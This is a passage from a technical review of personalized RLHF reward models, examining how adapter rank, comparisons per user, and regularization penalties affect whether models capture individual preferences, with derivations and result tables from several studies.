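The effect of personalization depends on which vector differs between users. If all users share a and each has their own b, every user's change is a multiple of the same function, a · h, which is equivalent to adding one basis reward. If all users share b and each has their own a, a user's change can be any linear function of h, so rank 1 in a layer with 4,096 inputs lets users differ in 4,096 independent ways.

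Nonlinear layers above the adapter let users' rewards differ in more ways, even when each user has only one private number. Suppose a lower layer passes on a response's length ℓ, a rank-1 adapter subtracts the user's private number t, and the layers above turn the result into the reward −|ℓ − t|. The user's ideal length is then t. If three users have ideal lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words, no weighted sum of two of their rewards gives the third. Reproducing the rewards of ten users with different ideal lengths would take ten basis rewards, although the adapter changes only one number per user.

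Predicting these users' choices takes fewer basis rewards than reproducing their rewards. As with PAL's ideal points, squaring the distance keeps the ranking and gives −ℓ² + 2tℓ plus a constant, so two basis rewards are enough. More complicated layers can also make this simplification impossible. They could use t to select a reward for brevity at one value, humour at another and formality at a third. One private number could then produce as many unrelated rankings as there are rewards to select.

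### Shared adapters for five TL;DR workers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, adapt a weight matrix to user u by adding B W_u. All users share B, which has k columns, and each user has a private W_u, which has k rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, each user has 4,096 private numbers at k = 1 and 32,768 at k = 8. In their code, B is the matrix that starts at zero. By LoRA's usual convention, that matrix is on the output side, so W_u determines which inputs the adapter responds to for each user.

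In the paper's theory, raising the adapter rank k has two opposing effects. It increases the number of comparisons needed per user, which is proportional to k(d₁/N + d₂), where N is the number of users and the adapted matrix is d₁ by d₂. It also reduces a bias term, which represents differences between users that a rank-k adapter can't express. If each user has a separate adapter, the number of comparisons needed per user is proportional to k(d₁ + d₂) instead. For a square matrix, sharing B across users therefore reduces the number by 40% with five users and by nearly half with many.

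The experiment used real labels from the five Reddit TL;DR workers who made the most annotations, with 5,373 training comparisons from each. On Llama-3 8B, the best shared-adapter method scored 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. On GPT-J 6B, the scores were 66.93% and 66.13%.

These gains are small, given that each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points on the 6,190 test comparisons. A different version of the method did better on each language model, and choosing the better version after the test makes the gains look slightly larger. Both of these versions started from an adapter trained on all five workers' data, so part of the improvement may come from a better shared starting point. The experiment compares ways of sharing and initializing the adapter, so it doesn't show whether a higher rank improves accuracy.

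### Private adapters of rank 2 to 16

Zhang and He (2026) varied the adapter rank in *Test-Time Personalization*, but they measured the quality of generated text rather than accuracy at comparing pairs of texts. They trained a separate reward model for each user, with a private adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each news article, a language model wrote 30 candidate headlines in the style of a given author, and that author's reward model picked one. They scored the chosen headline with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the headline the author actually wrote. The data came from the 30 authors with the longest histories.

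| Reward model | Adapter rank | Correlation with ROUGE | ROUGE of the chosen headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 0.733 | 0.136 |
| Standard | 4 | 0.735 | 0.138 |
| Standard | 8 | 0.790 | 0.139 |
| Standard | 16 | 0.758 | 0.138 |
| With learned variance | 8 | 0.916 | 0.179 |

Choosing a headline at random gives about 0.128. The four standard models differ by at most 0.003, while standard deviations over ten repetitions of the main experiments were as high as 0.007, so the sweep shows no detectable effect of rank. Changing the training loss had a much larger effect, raising ROUGE by 0.040 at the same rank of 8. The model trained with this loss, shown in the last row, predicts a variance as well as a score, which reduces the influence of examples it can't predict well.

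Zhang and He left this better model out of the sweep and tested it only at rank 8 and without an adapter. It closed 49% of the gap between a random choice and the best available headline at rank 8, but only 17% without an adapter. The adapter clearly helped, but the best rank for this model could be any from 1 upward.

ROUGE could also stay flat while pairwise accuracy changed, because it depends only on which headline is ranked first, not on the order of the other 29. The correlation in the table, which uses all the candidate headlines, was highest at adapter rank 8, although ROUGE was almost the same at every rank.

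Even at the lowest rank in the sweep, each author's adapter has many more parameters than a user embedding in a basis model. Qwen2.5-1.5B is 1,536 units wide, so a rank-2 adapter on one square matrix has 6,144 parameters, and each author's reward model also has its own output network. The sweep therefore compares thousands of parameters per author with tens of thousands, and does not show whether two or ten would have worked as well.

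## How does the amount of data change the rank that looks best?

In theory, more data should raise the best rank, because a model needs data to estimate each extra dimension. Experiments with real annotators have not tested this properly, because none of the rank sweeps described so far was repeated on the same people with different amounts of data. The sweeps' best ranks are also hard to compare with each other, since the data per person ranges from about nine comparisons to more than a hundred.

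A higher rank is harder to estimate accurately because it adds weights for each user, which are estimated from the same few comparisons, and parameters in the shared basis, which are estimated from all users' comparisons together.

### What an extra weight costs each user

Suppose the K basis rewards are already known, and a researcher fits one user's K weights to n comparisons by maximum likelihood. For two responses whose basis rewards differ by the vector d, the error in the fitted reward difference is (ŵ − w) · d, where w holds the true weights and ŵ the fitted ones. If the user's true chance of choosing the first response is p, a small error ε in the reward difference raises the expected log-loss by about p(1 − p)ε²/2. Averaging over comparisons gives

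excess log-loss ≈ ½ (ŵ − w)ᵀ I (ŵ − w), where I is the average of p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

The Fisher information I measures how much one comparison reveals about the weights. When n is large, the errors in ŵ have covariance I⁻¹/n. The expected excess is then half the trace of I · I⁻¹/n, which is K/(2n). The matrix I cancels out, so each weight adds 1/(2n) to the expected excess, whatever its basis reward measures.

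Log-loss is measured in nats, and guessing at 50% gives a log-loss of 0.69 nats per comparison. To convert the log-loss added by fitting an extra weight into accuracy, suppose a model always gives its preferred response a probability of 64%. Its log-loss is then 0.45 nats for a correct prediction and 1.02 for a wrong one, a difference of 0.575. Raising accuracy from 64% to 65% lowers the average log-loss by a hundredth of that, or about 0.006 nats. An extra weight that raises accuracy by this much therefore reduces log-loss overall only with more than about 87 comparisons per user. In general, with n comparisons per user, an extra weight has to add about 87/n percentage points of accuracy to offset the log-loss it adds.

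None of the papers includes this calculation, which follows from standard large-sample theory and applies to weights fitted without a penalty. A penalty that shrinks each user's weight towards the population average greatly reduces the accuracy lost to estimation error. If users' weights are normally distributed around that average and the penalty has the best possible strength, a weight that could add one point of accuracy adds n/(n + 87) points after n comparisons. This gain is never negative, and it reaches half a point at 87 comparisons.

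The table applies both formulas to an extra weight that would add one point if its exact value were known.

| Training data | Comparisons per user | Net effect without a penalty | Net effect with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as used by Bose and colleagues | about 4 | large loss | less than +0.1 points |
| PRISM, as used by Lee and colleagues | about 9 | large loss | +0.1 |
| Reddit TL;DR, unseen workers | 50 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
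| Community Alignment, as used by Eldagla and colleagues | equivalent to about 68 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Reddit TL;DR, seen workers | 100 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR, seen workers | 150 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR, half of each worker's pairs | about 1,900 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The Community Alignment row needs an adjustment because a typical annotator's 135 training pairs come from only 45 choices of one response out of four. When the four responses are about equally attractive, each choice gives 1.5 times as much information as a single comparison, so the 45 choices are equivalent to about 68 independent comparisons.

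The two right-hand columns imply that, for the same people, the way accuracy changes with rank depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, accuracy falls as K grows beyond what the data can support, so a rank of one can look best. With a well-chosen penalty, accuracy levels off because the model hardly uses the extra weights, and any rank looks equally good.

### When the 87-comparison rule fails

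The formula is unreliable when n is not much larger than K. With eight weights and five comparisons, some set of weights will almost always predict all five choices. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow, so there is no finite best fit. Simplex weights can't grow this way, and because they sum to one, only K − 1 of them are free.

How many nats a point of accuracy is worth also depends on how confident the model is. If reward differences are normally distributed and the model's probabilities are accurate, one point is worth about 0.009 nats, and the break-even number falls from 87 to about 57.

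Trained models can depart much further from the assumption. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues measured a log-loss of 0.686 for the shared model, which was 60.1% accurate, and 0.635 for VRF, which was 61.8% accurate. If each model's confidence in every comparison had equaled its accuracy, the losses would have been 0.673 and 0.665. The actual gap was more than six times as large, partly because the shared model was overconfident. On TL;DR with 100 comparisons per seen worker, the shared model predicted 59.5% of choices correctly, but its log-loss was 0.757, which is worse than giving each response a 50% probability. An extra weight can therefore make the probabilities much worse while reducing accuracy far less.

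The formula also assumes that the comparisons used for fitting resemble the test comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose each new comparison to most reduce uncertainty about a user's weights. In their simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. By that measure, each weight takes a little over a third as many comparisons to estimate.

Finally, a weight can add far more than one point of accuracy. The simulated users in Attributes differ strongly, and PReF has to estimate eight weights for each new user, one per basis reward. It nevertheless scored 77% after five answers from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Without the penalty PReF puts on the weights, five answers could not have determined all eight.

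A simulation by Lee and colleagues shows the difficulty of estimation more directly. They ran PReF on PersonalLLM, where seen users had 45 comparisons each and unseen users had nine.

| Diversity of users | Shared model, seen / unseen | PReF, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (α = 0.001) | 90.3% / 90.5% | 94.4% / 81.1% |
| Middle (α = 0.01) | 91.1% / 91.0% | 94.0% / 82.4% |
| Lowest (α = 0.1) | 94.8% / 94.6% | 94.3% / 90.4% |

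For the most diverse users, PReF was 4 points more accurate than the shared model with 45 comparisons per user, but 9 points less accurate with nine. Part of the gap may arise because PReF learned its basis from the seen users, but LoRe did too, and its accuracy was only 0.8 points lower for unseen users. PReF's signed weights have more freedom than LoRe's simplex weights, which is a disadvantage when a user supplies few comparisons.

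VRF performs best at K = 12 on PRISM, which seems to contradict the formula. However, the formula assumes that each user's weights are fitted independently, while VRF computes them with an encoder trained on all the seen users. This moves most of the estimation error from the individual to the shared part of the model. With nine comparisons per person, fitting twelve weights independently would add about 0.66 nats of loss, nearly as much as the loss from guessing.

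### How many comparisons the shared basis needs

In a linear model on embeddings of 4,096 numbers, each basis reward adds 4,096 shared parameters. The Community Alignment experiment by Eldagla and colleagues had about 27,000 pairs available for training and 9,010 held-out pairs, a fifth of the total.

| K | Basis parameters | Weights for 200 users | Training pairs per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
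| 1 | 4,096 | 200 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 20,480 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 32,768 | 1,600 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 81,920 | 4,000 | 0.3 |

The basis accounts for about 95% of the parameters at every K. The user weights are few in total, but each user's weights have to be learned from that user's own data.

A linear classifier can fit random choices if there are at most about two comparisons per parameter. One column could therefore memorize about 8,000 pairs, but this experiment has 27,000. If the same ratio holds for several columns, about four could memorize them all. This estimate is rough because the result applies to a single linear classifier and independent pairs, not to products of columns and user weights.

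LoRe's results fit this estimate, because its accuracy fell clearly below the pretrained reward model's only when K was 5 or more. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of the held-out pairs, while RBD correctly predicted 72.5% of the training pairs and 67% of the held-out pairs. LoRe had therefore memorized individual choices, including some that depended on chance or on details that don't recur.

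With smaller datasets, such as PRISM and TL;DR in the original LoRe experiments, one column is already enough to fit every training choice, so raising K adds parameters that aren't needed for this.

However, the number of parameters overstates how much a model has to learn, because many directions in embedding space hardly affect the ranking of real responses. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted RBD to each half. The two shared directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The first half's direction was 67.0% accurate on the second half's held-out pairs, almost the same as the 67.2% accuracy of the second half's own direction. The data left most of the 4,096 numbers poorly determined, but this had little effect on predictions.

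### How a penalty limits the effective rank

RBD has the same number of columns as LoRe at each K, so the difference in overfitting comes from the way they are fitted. RBD adds two penalties to the log-loss:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × the average over users of ‖V δ_u‖².

The first limits the size of the shared direction and the second limits the size of the per-user deviations. Neither depends directly on K. A larger basis gives the deviations more directions to use, but using them still increases the penalty, so a direction helps the objective only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty.

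As a simplified example, suppose a model with K = 8 has one shared dimension and seven equally strong dimensions of disagreement. If each of the seven has a singular value one tenth as large as the shared one, the effective rank is 4.4. If a stronger penalty shrinks them to one hundredth, the effective rank drops to 1.4, although K is still 8. The penalty can therefore make the model behave almost like a shared reward model without removing any columns.

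Eldagla and colleagues chose the penalties in 33 tuning runs, all at K = 8, from a grid of values between 0.001 and 10. They selected 0.01 for the shared direction and 10 for the deviations. Since 10 was the largest value in the grid, an even stronger penalty on deviations might have done as well or better. Fixing both penalties makes the effect of K easier to isolate, but the sweep then doesn't show the best accuracy at each K. The best penalty on deviations might be weaker at K = 2 and stronger at K = 20.

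An additional test makes it less likely that the strong penalty suppressed useful deviations. Eldagla and colleagues repeated the fit with nine values of λ_δ from 0 to 16, and the contribution of the deviations was within noise at every value. With no penalty (λ_δ = 0), it was −0.12 points (standard deviation 0.24).

By the formula above, eight unpenalized weights per user should have caused a larger loss. RBD also stops training when its validation objective levels off, which may have kept the deviations small. Accuracy also tends to suffer less than log-loss from errors in the weights. But this test was not a full sweep of ranks, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with K when λ_δ is 0.

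LoRe had no comparable protection in this experiment because Eldagla and colleagues switched off its penalty, which pulls the basis towards the pretrained reward model. They describe this as the most favorable setting for LoRe. That is doubtful at K = 5 and above, because a very strong penalty would turn LoRe into the pretrained model, which was about 3 points more accurate. The experiment therefore compares an unpenalized method with a tuned one, and it doesn't show that a tuned LoRe would also lose accuracy at a higher rank.

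### Does a longer history make personal weights useful?

The closest test on real annotators is RBD's few-shot experiment. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 Community Alignment annotators, froze the basis and the shared direction, and fitted a deviation for each of 60 new annotators. The pretrained reward model was 63.8% accurate for the new annotators.

| Comparisons per new user | Shared direction only | With a fitted deviation | Difference in points |
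|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation was slightly harmful at every number of comparisons tested, but less so with 25 or 50 than with 5 or 10. The small reversal between 25 and 50 is probably noise, since the results are averages over only three seeds. The formula predicts that the loss from adaptation will shrink in this way when the weights capture mostly noise. If the annotators had strong preferences that the basis could represent, adaptation should have begun to help as the number of comparisons grew.

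The penalty could delay that point. RBD's objective averages the log-loss over comparisons, so adding comparisons doesn't weaken the penalty relative to the loss. If the few-shot fits used the same objective, more comparisons reduced the noise, but the penalty kept shrinking real differences by about the same proportion. A penalty that weakens with more data would be a fairer test at 50 comparisons.

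Eldagla and colleagues also separately analyzed annotators with at least 200 pairs (141 people) and at least 250 pairs (37 people), and found no gain from personalization in either group. These groups don't have much more data than the full sample, whose median is 225 pairs. With 40% set aside for validation and testing, someone with 250 pairs has about 150 for training, which come from only about 50 choices. The result makes it less likely that personalization helped most annotators but the average was pulled down by those with few pairs. It provides little evidence about people with thousands of comparisons.

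On Reddit TL;DR, Cai and colleagues compared 100 and 150 training pairs per seen worker. The extra pairs raised accuracy by about 0.3 points for the shared model and LoRe and by about 0.4 for MRM, so the personalized models' lead over the shared model hardly changed. This is not surprising, because by the formula the extra 50 pairs reduce the accuracy lost per weight by only 0.3 points, and the standard deviations for seen or unseen workers alone were about one point.

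MRM's accuracy rose by 0.5 points for the unseen workers and by 0.3 points for the seen workers. The unseen workers had 50 pairs in both settings, so any real improvement for them must have come from a better basis or better starting weights.

In the original LoRe paper and in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, LoRe's lead over the shared model shrank between 100 and 150 pairs because the shared model improved more than LoRe did. So more comparisons per person don't necessarily favor personalization when the shared part of the model is also short of data.

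### More users or more comparisons from each user?

The effect of more data on the best rank depends on how the dataset grows. More comparisons per user reduce the error in estimating that user's weights. More users leave this error unchanged but provide more data for learning the basis and more examples of how people differ.

Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that separates the two. It limits the difference between a model's average loss on the training data and its expected loss over the whole population. For a given model and a large number m of training users, each with n comparisons, the bound is roughly proportional to

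√((A/n + B)/m).

A is the variance of the loss between comparisons by the same user, and B is the variance between users' average losses. Increasing n, the number of comparisons per user, reduces only the first term. B/m does not change, because a fixed group of users may not be representative of the population.

Suppose, for example, that A is 0.2 and B is 0.01. With 200 users and 135 comparisons each, doubling the comparisons per user lowers the bound by about 3%, while doubling the number of users lowers it by 29%. Spreading the original 27,000 comparisons over 2,700 users, with ten each, would cut the bound by more than half.

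For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one comparison per user. That is not a good design for learning several basis rewards, because a model can learn which preferences go together only from people who made at least two choices. If each person judges one pair, the data show how popular each response is, but not whether people who prefer short answers also prefer formal ones. The bound does not reflect this problem because it describes how reliably the training data measure a model's loss, not how well they determine each person's weights.

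RBD's shared direction seems to improve slowly with more annotators. It was 66.6% accurate when fitted to 140 annotators, about 67.0% with 200, 67.2% with 471 and 67.9% with 941. The comparison is rough because the test pairs differ between these fits and the larger samples include only annotators with at least 100 pairs. Eldagla and colleagues used K = 8 for the two largest samples and did not repeat the rank sweep on them.

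The number of users also limits how many basis rewards can be useful. The VRF sweep on TL;DR had only 20 seen workers, so at K = 20 it had as many basis rewards as workers. PRISM had 623 seen users. The larger number of users could explain why accuracy peaked at a higher K on PRISM, even though each PRISM user supplied far fewer comparisons. But both peaks are so shallow that the difference between them may be due to chance.

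Shenfeld and colleagues varied the size of PReF's training set, using GPT-4o's labels for PRISM prompts. The area under the ROC curve rose steadily as they added data. Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones, but the gap shrank as the dataset grew. The result shows that a better basis improves predictions for simulated users. It doesn't separate the effect of more users from that of more response pairs, or show whether more data would have moved the elbow at six basis rewards.

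Overlap between users also matters. In PReF's version of PRISM, 50 simulated users judged each response pair, while in the original dataset no two people judged the same pair. With overlap, a 25–25 split is direct evidence that users disagree about a pair or chose at random. Without it, a model has to infer disagreement by comparing users' choices on different pairs, which works only if its embeddings capture what the responses have in common.

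When several users label the same pairs, a fixed number of labels covers less content. PReF's roughly 110,000 labels cover only 2,262 distinct pairs. For a linear basis on 4,096-number embeddings, the embedding differences within those pairs would span at most 2,262 directions, so the data would provide no information about the rest. Overlap makes it easier to find where users disagree, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed to fit one user's K weights.

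### Which ranks and dataset sizes are still untested?

Barreto and colleagues varied both the number of learned features and the number of training users, but only in simulation. None of the papers fills the gaps below for real annotators, although existing datasets would be enough to fill most of them.

| Untested with real annotators | Suitable data | Accuracy an unpenalized extra weight must add |
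|---|---|---|
| K = 1, 2, 3 and higher with more than 1,000 comparisons per person | Reddit TL;DR, 40 workers with about 1,900 training pairs each | 0.05 points |
| K = 1 to 20 with 10, 25, 50 and 100 comparisons from the same people | Community Alignment | from 9 points down to 0.9 |
| K = 1 to 20 with 100 to 900 users and equal amounts of data per user | Community Alignment, 941 annotators with at least 100 pairs | the same for any number of users |
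| K = 1 to 20 with and without overlap, for the same total number of labels | Community Alignment, 2,582 prompts with at least ten judges each | depends on comparisons per user |
| K = 1, 2 and 3 in VRF | PRISM and Reddit TL;DR | not applicable, because an encoder sets the weights |

The first of these tests would be the most informative about small preferences. With 1,900 comparisons per worker, estimating a second or third weight adds almost no error, so a lack of data per person could not explain a flat curve. However, there are few workers, and they may not represent the range of preferences in a larger population. They also judged only summaries, which probably leave less room for disagreement than PRISM's conversations about values and controversial topics.

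Testing several values of K at several dataset sizes would take little computation. Once the embeddings exist, one RBD fit with K = 8 and 200 Community Alignment users takes Eldagla and colleagues about three minutes on a CPU, and their whole sweep took about an hour and a half. Each combination of K and dataset size would need its own penalties, because otherwise a change in the best rank could come from the tuning instead of the data.

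## What does a flat accuracy curve show about individual preferences?

A flat curve alone doesn't show whether people's preferences differ. RBD's accuracy on Community Alignment was the same from one basis reward to twenty, and at least four explanations fit that result. One or two dimensions may capture how people differ. People may hardly differ on these response pairs, so the shared direction accounts for all the accuracy. They may differ but supply too few comparisons for a model to estimate how. Or the model may have learned the differences, but they raise accuracy too little to notice.

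| Explanation | Accuracy after removing the per-user terms | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One or two dimensions capture the differences | falls | With plenty of data, users' own terms beat other users' terms at K = 2, and a third dimension adds nothing |
| The shared direction accounts for everything | stays the same | Two people agree on a pair as often as one person agrees with their own earlier choice |
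| Too few comparisons per user | stays the same or rises | A gain appears when the same people supply more comparisons |
| Accuracy is too coarse | stays about the same | Log-loss improves, or accuracy improves on pairs that divide other annotators |

The test in the second row doesn't need a reward model. If people agree with their own earlier choices 75% of the time and with each other 65% of the time, they have individual preferences, regardless of the results of a rank sweep. Community Alignment already has the data to measure agreement between people, because at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Measuring how often people agree with their own earlier choices requires asking some of them to judge the same responses again.

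Common instructions probably don't explain the strong shared direction on Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinions. Many other preference datasets give annotators a rubric.

### Removing and swapping the per-user terms

Eldagla and colleagues set every per-user deviation to zero after training RBD on Community Alignment. The deviations had contributed −0.07 points to accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across ranks and seeds. This is evidence against the first explanation, because removing the deviations would have lowered accuracy if they had captured large differences between people. Weakening or removing the penalty on deviations gave the same result, so the penalty alone doesn't explain it.

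At K = 1, RBD reversed the shared ranking in 13 of 1,000 user fits. If the shared direction had been right on 67% of these users' held-out pairs, as it was on average, the reversals would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.44 points. In the removal test, the measured drop was 0.07 points. Assuming a typical number of test pairs per user, the shared direction was right on only about 53% of these users' pairs, and its reverse was right on 47%. In the training data, these users appeared to prefer the reverse of the shared ranking, but neither direction predicted their held-out choices well.

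The second test compares a direction fitted to the user with one fitted to another user chosen at random. For the simulated personas, the user's own direction was 40 points more accurate, averaged over four seeds. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the two directions were about equally accurate.

The swap result adds less to the removal test than it seems to. Eldagla and colleagues found that the fitted user directions were close to the shared direction, and swapping directions that are nearly the same can hardly change any predictions. Repeating the swap without penalizing deviations from the shared direction would be a more independent test, because the users' directions could then differ more.

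A positive difference would also have needed careful interpretation. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examined the same kind of test on a different task, in which a language model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories using six earlier articles from the user's profile. They replaced these six articles with articles from a random user, articles from a user with a similar profile, or a mixture of other people's articles that matched the originals in category and content.

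| Replacement | Advantage of own history, seen users | Advantage of own history, unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | 11.0 points (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 points (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 points (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 points (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Mixture with matching categories | −0.1 points (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 points (−1.5 to 0.5) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Most of the apparent benefit of a user's own history came from its topics, so comparing users with random other users greatly overstated the value of knowing who the user was. The same could happen on PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. A direction fitted to someone who asks only about religion may predict that person's choices better than a stranger's direction does, even if everyone judges those answers the same way. But this problem can only create or enlarge a difference, so it doesn't explain why RBD's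 difference was zero.

Romanova and colleagues also found that removing user information only at test time overstates its value. In their main experiment, the model lost 4.8 points when they hid the user's history, but it was only 2.3 points better than a model trained without any history. Because this kind of test tends to overstate the contribution of user information, the fact that it showed no contribution in RBD is stronger evidence against a useful personal component.

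### A preference planted in PRISM

A method may find no individual preferences because it is unable to detect them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's real response embeddings. They chose a direction r in embedding space and removed the component along r from the embedding difference between each pair's chosen and rejected responses. Then they divided the users into two groups and added a fixed amount of r to this difference for one group and subtracted it for the other.

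Each user had 15 pairs, about as many as a typical PRISM participant has in the held-out data. The table gives results for a random direction r, with signal strength as a multiple of the median length of the real embedding differences. Directions based on two concepts, confidence and fluency, gave accuracies within about a point of those in the table.

| Strength | RBD accuracy | User's own direction | One direction for everyone | Users matched to the right group |
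|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% | 99% |
| 4.0 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% | 100% |

RBD can therefore recover a strong individual preference from PRISM-like data with 15 pairs per user. If PRISM's participants had split into two groups with preferences this strong and simple, the fitted deviations should have improved accuracy on the original data.

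However, a strength of 0.5 is very high. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so the component of an embedding difference along a random direction is typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the difference's length. The planted component is 32 times as large. The planted signal is also present in every pair, whereas in real data a taste for formal answers affects only the pairs in which one response is more formal than the other.

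The planted preference is also simple. Like the formatting fault in LoRe's code, it adds a nearly constant vector to every embedding difference, but the vector's sign depends on the user's group instead of being the same for everyone. Once a model has learned r from all the users together, it needs only one bit of information about each user.

RBD's accuracy was the same at preference strengths of 0.5 and 4.0, so 0.5 was already strong enough for its best performance. The user's own direction scored 89.84% at the highest strength for all three choices of r, which suggests that something other than preference strength limited accuracy. The experiment shows only that the weakest preference RBD can detect must lie between 0 and 0.5. Testing strengths such as 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 would narrow this range.

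Other preferences may be strong but have a form that a linear reward can't represent. Someone whose ideal answer is 200 words long prefers the longer of two short answers and the shorter of two long ones, so no single weight on length predicts both choices. Someone else may want short recipes but long explanations of medical results. RBD could represent that taste only if the embedding contained a separate direction for length in each context. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out preferences that are weaker or encoded differently.

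### The smallest gain the test could detect

The Community Alignment test set has n = 9,010 held-out pairs. If they were independent, an accuracy of 67% would have a standard error of

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 9,010) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 points.

The pairs aren't fully independent, since each choice of one response out of four gives three pairs. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test set would have only about 3,000 independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.86 points. Differences between annotators could increase the standard error further.

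The full model and the shared direction are tested on the same pairs, so only pairs on which their predictions differ affect the gain in accuracy. Let b be the share of pairs that only the full model gets right, and c the share that only the shared direction gets right. The full model's gain is b − c, and when it is small, its standard error is about √((b + c)/n), where n is the number of test pairs. Testing the two models on separate sets of this size would give a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference, even if the pairs were independent.

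| Share of predictions the per-user terms change | Standard error of the gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 points | 1 point |
| 3% | 0.18 points | 3 points |
| 10% | 0.33 points | 10 points |

The observed standard deviation of 0.19 points is about what sampling would produce if the per-user terms changed 3% of the predictions. The measured contribution is −0.07 points, and under that assumption the upper end of its 95% interval is about +0.3 points, or about +0.5 if the three pairs from each choice always changed together. The removal test can therefore rule out a gain of one point, but not a gain of 0.2 points.

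This limit applies to the gain that RBD achieved. The gain could be much larger if each user's weights were known exactly, because estimating them from little data loses part of it. By the formula for the best penalty in the previous section, the fraction lost depends on how many weights share the available gain. Suppose individual preferences could add two points, and each annotator supplies the equivalent of 68 independent comparisons. The model would gain about 1.2 points if one weight accounted for all of the available gain, 0.6 points if four weights shared it equally, and 0.2 points if sixteen did. RBD's tests could detect a gain of 1.2 points and probably one of 0.6, but not one of 0.2.

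A flat curve is stronger evidence against one large difference between people than against many small ones. If people differ slightly in sixteen ways, each dimension may improve accuracy too little to detect with the current amount of data. The curve would then look flat from K = 1 to K = 20.

### How much people can disagree without affecting accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so two people's rewards can differ without changing many predictions. Suppose their reward directions are an angle θ apart, and embedding differences are equally likely to point in any direction. Only the part of a difference that lies in the plane of the two directions matters. In that plane, each person's boundary between preferring the first and the second response is a line perpendicular to their direction. The two lines cross at the angle θ, and the people disagree when the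 difference falls in one of the two wedges between them. Together these wedges cover 2θ out of 2π, which gives

share of pairs on which they disagree = θ/π.

If a user always chooses the response their own reward ranks higher, replacing the shared reward direction with the user's own raises accuracy by θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Noise in the user's choices makes this gain smaller. If the user chooses the higher-ranked response with probability q on every pair, their own direction has accuracy q, and the gain falls to (2q − 1)θ/π.

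*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rough estimate of q. Ten participants judged response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, so q = 0.80 and noise removes 40% of the visible gain. Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had originally rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". The sample is small, and the pairs tested whether assistants should use personal memories, so q could be quite different on Community Alignment.

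The difference between 74% and 59% suggests that errors are more common on close pairs. This shrinks the gain further, because two similar directions disagree mainly about close pairs, on which the user's own choice is nearly random. Suppose the reward differences are normally distributed and the user's choice depends on the reward difference plus normal noise. If the user's own direction scores q, a direction at angle θ from it scores

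½ + arcsin(ρ cos θ)/π, with ρ = sin(π(q − ½)).

For small angles, the gain from using the user's own direction is now proportional to θ² instead of θ, so halving the angle divides the gain by four.

| Angle between user and shared direction | Gain without noise | 20% errors, equally likely on all pairs | 20% errors, mostly on close pairs | 33% errors, mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
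| 10° | 5.6 points | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 20° | 11.1 points | 6.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 30° | 16.7 points | 10.0 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 60° | 33.3 points | 20.0 | 16.7 | 8.8 |
| 90° | 50.0 points | 30.0 | 30.0 | 17.0 |

The last column is the most relevant to Community Alignment, where the best models in the sweep are wrong on about 33% of pairs. It counts all of these errors as noise. Under that assumption, a 10° angle between each user's direction and the shared direction gives a gain of 0.3 points, which is at the detection limit even if the model uses each user's exact direction. Two users who each differ from the shared direction by 10°, in unrelated ways, are about 14° apart. They would disagree on 8% of pairs if they made no errors, but the removal test could miss this.

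Real embedding differences don't point equally in all directions, so the angle between two vectors can be a misleading measure of how often they disagree. RBD's two shared directions, from separate halves of the annotators, have a cosine similarity of 0.37. This is an angle of 68°, for which the formula predicts disagreement on 38% of pairs. But their scores have a correlation of 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of only about 23° and, if the scores are normally distributed, disagreement on 13% of pairs. For real data, the formula should therefore use the correlation between scores instead of cos θ.

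In the same comparison, the two directions disagree on an estimated one pair in eight or so, but their accuracies on the second half's held-out pairs differ by only 0.2 points because each direction is right about equally often where they disagree. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same preferences.

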